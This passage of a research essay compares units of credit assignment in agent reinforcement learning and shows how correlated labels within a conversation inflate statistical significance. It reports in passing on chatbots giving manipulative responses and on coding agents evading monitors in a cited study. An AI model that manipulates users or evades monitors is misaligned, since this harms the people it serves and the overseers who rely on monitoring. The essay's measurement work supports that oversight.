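The spans averaged 4.41 steps on ALFWorld, 3.92 on WebShop and 2.24 on questions that required a search engine. The method beat GRPO by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points in all eight comparisons. But it also added a teacher, hints and matching, so these gains don't measure the effect of the spans alone.

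A smaller experiment on WebShop comes closer. When the teacher judged each step only at its own position, success fell from 78.9% to 71.9%. With the matching restored, Chen and colleagues changed only the unit that received credit:

| Unit of credit | WebShop success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| Spans that follow the agent's decisions | 78.9% | 87.9 |
| Single steps | 77.3% | 86.3 |
| Tokens | 71.1% | 81.6 |
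| Random spans | 69.5% | 78.9 |

All four success rates are consistent with a test set of 128 tasks. If that was the size, decision spans beat single steps by only two tasks, a lead that another training run could easily reverse. The larger gaps are more convincing, though a ten-task lead over tokens is still not conclusive. Accurate judgment seems to have mattered at least as much as finding a better unit than the step.

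### Can a unit be too small?

The cleanest comparison of units comes from Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. They trained an agent in four environments, calculating its advantage either once per response (here, one step) or once per token, and kept the rewards, budgets, prompts and training schedule the same. The agent solved 54.4% of 512 test tasks with one advantage per response and 50.1% with one per token.

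The per-token version did 7.8 points worse on coding, 7.7 on research questions and 3.1 on shopping. It did 1.6 points better on developing machine-learning models, a difference of about two tasks out of 128. Luo and colleagues attribute the general pattern to noisy estimates. A reward arrives once per response, so to split it among tokens, the system has to estimate how promising each half-written response is. Because of that noise, the smallest unit is not automatically the most precise.

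Other researchers use two levels at once. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) first sets how much credit an action deserves, then divides it among the action's tokens. *VETTA* (2026) does something similar. In one of its runs, an agent had to look at a book under a lamp. Its last action as a whole received an advantage of 1.875, while the words that named the lamp received about 2.3. For L8, a method like this could in principle penalize the name of the schema file more than the rest of the edit command.

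Even a controlled comparison can give different answers depending on what the researcher holds constant. *Segment Policy Optimization* trained a small model on school math problems, dividing its answers at tokens that the model had been unsure about. Dividing at every second such token was only slightly better than at every fifth, while dividing at every hundredth was much worse. Scoring segments instead of whole answers raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.0%. When both versions updated the model only on the uncertain tokens, the figures were 53.6% and 56.7%, so the advantage of segments shrank from 9.3 points to 3.1 even though the boundaries were placed in the same way.

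Zhang recommends comparing methods of credit assignment using the same model, data, training algorithm and number of runs. By that standard, the evidence that assigning credit by step works better than assigning it by token is fairly good but rests on two experiments. The evidence for spans of several steps is weaker. Wei's experiment adds little, because it didn't compare phases with other boundaries.

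A unit that trains a better model also doesn't necessarily identify what caused an outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between two commands based on a server setting that the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. The first command might work under either setting and the second only under the one where the agent uses it, or the reverse might be true. The log would look the same in both cases. Zhang formalizes this argument and concludes that text alone may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. To find out, a researcher has to restore the situation before the action and try the alternative.

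### Turns from one conversation are not independent

The choice of unit also affects what researchers find when no training is involved. Sometimes it visibly changes the result, as in *ToolTurns*, where success was much lower per dialogue than per request. It can also affect how certain a result is, which is harder to see.

Labels from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. A user who is annoyed in one turn is likely to be annoyed in the next, and an agent that has broken a condition may leave it broken for the rest of the run. Forty labels from one conversation therefore carry less information than one label from each of forty conversations. Write $m$ for the number of labels per conversation and $\rho$ for the correlation between any two labels from the same conversation. When a study estimates an average rate, the *design effect*,

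$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

is the factor by which the resemblance reduces the effective number of labels.

Suppose a developer labels all 40 turns in each of 1,000 conversations, and the correlation between labels within a conversation is 0.2. The design effect is $1 + 39 \times 0.2 = 8.8$, so the 40,000 labels provide as much information as about 4,500 independent ones. If half the turns contain pushback, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 40,000 independent labels. An apparent improvement of one point could therefore be due to chance.

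More turns from the same conversations barely help. With a correlation of 0.2, a conversation can never be worth more than five independent labels, however long it is, and 40 turns already provide about 4.5. Spreading the same number of labels over more conversations helps a lot:

| Conversations | Turns labeled in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 8.8 | 4,545 |
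| 8,000 | 5 | 1.8 | 22,222 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 1 | 40,000 |

But a labeler often has to read the earlier conversation to judge a turn, as with L8, so labeling one turn in each of 40,000 conversations could require far more reading than labeling every turn in 1,000 of them.

### How many findings survive the correction

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how much this matters in a dataset of 202 conversations between four people and various chatbots. The conversations contained 11,639 pairs of a user's message and the chatbot's response. A language model had labeled each pair for three features, such as whether the response was manipulative. Schessl tested 113 combinations of a label and a numerical measure of the text for correlation.

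When the tests treated every pair as independent, 65 correlations were statistically significant, even after a standard adjustment for running many tests. Schessl then applied two corrections and required a finding to pass both. One reduces the sample size according to how closely each value follows the previous one:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \frac{1 - \rho_x \rho_y}{1 + \rho_x \rho_y},$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations between neighboring values of the measure and of the label. If these are 0.8 and 0.33, then 200 pairs count as about 117, and a correlation of 0.15 goes from significant ($p = 0.034$) to not significant ($p = 0.11$). The other correction, a *bootstrap*, draws whole conversations at random 2,000 times and checks how often the correlation changes sign.

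Of the 65 findings, 35 survived the correction, and 30 remained after Schessl also adjusted for the number of tests. The formula alone would have kept all 65, so the bootstrap removed the findings that failed the correction. Unlike the formula, the bootstrap also accounts for how much conversations differ from one another.

One measure had a correlation of 0.186 with manipulative responses across more than 11,000 pairs, which looks like very strong evidence of a link. After Schessl subtracted each conversation's average from its values, the correlation fell to 0.024. Conversations that scored high on the measure did tend to contain more manipulation, but the measure was almost no help in identifying which turns were manipulative. An overseer who used it to flag individual turns would have misunderstood what it detects.

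A finding that fails the corrected test may still be true, because the stricter test also misses more real effects. Some evidence suggests that the correction separated better findings from worse ones. When Schessl searched 152 of the conversations and checked the results on 36 unseen ones, 10 of the 35 findings that had passed the corrected test held up, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the ordinary test. Both rates are low, and the groups are small.

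The proportion that failed also depends heavily on the data. One person supplied 79% of the pairs, and without that person only 13 of 40 significant findings survived. On three public collections of human conversation, 52 of 53 survived. Each collection had at least a thousand conversations, and its labels didn't persist from one turn to the next.

The same problem occurs at higher levels, since one user's sessions also resemble each other. One user accounted for much of the severe monitor evasion in Transluce's study of coding agents, so the rate could easily be different for another group of users. An analyst can deal with this by drawing whole users instead of whole sessions, if there are enough users. None of these corrections is possible if the records don't show which actions belong together, as with the tool calls that Anthropic could not group into sessions.
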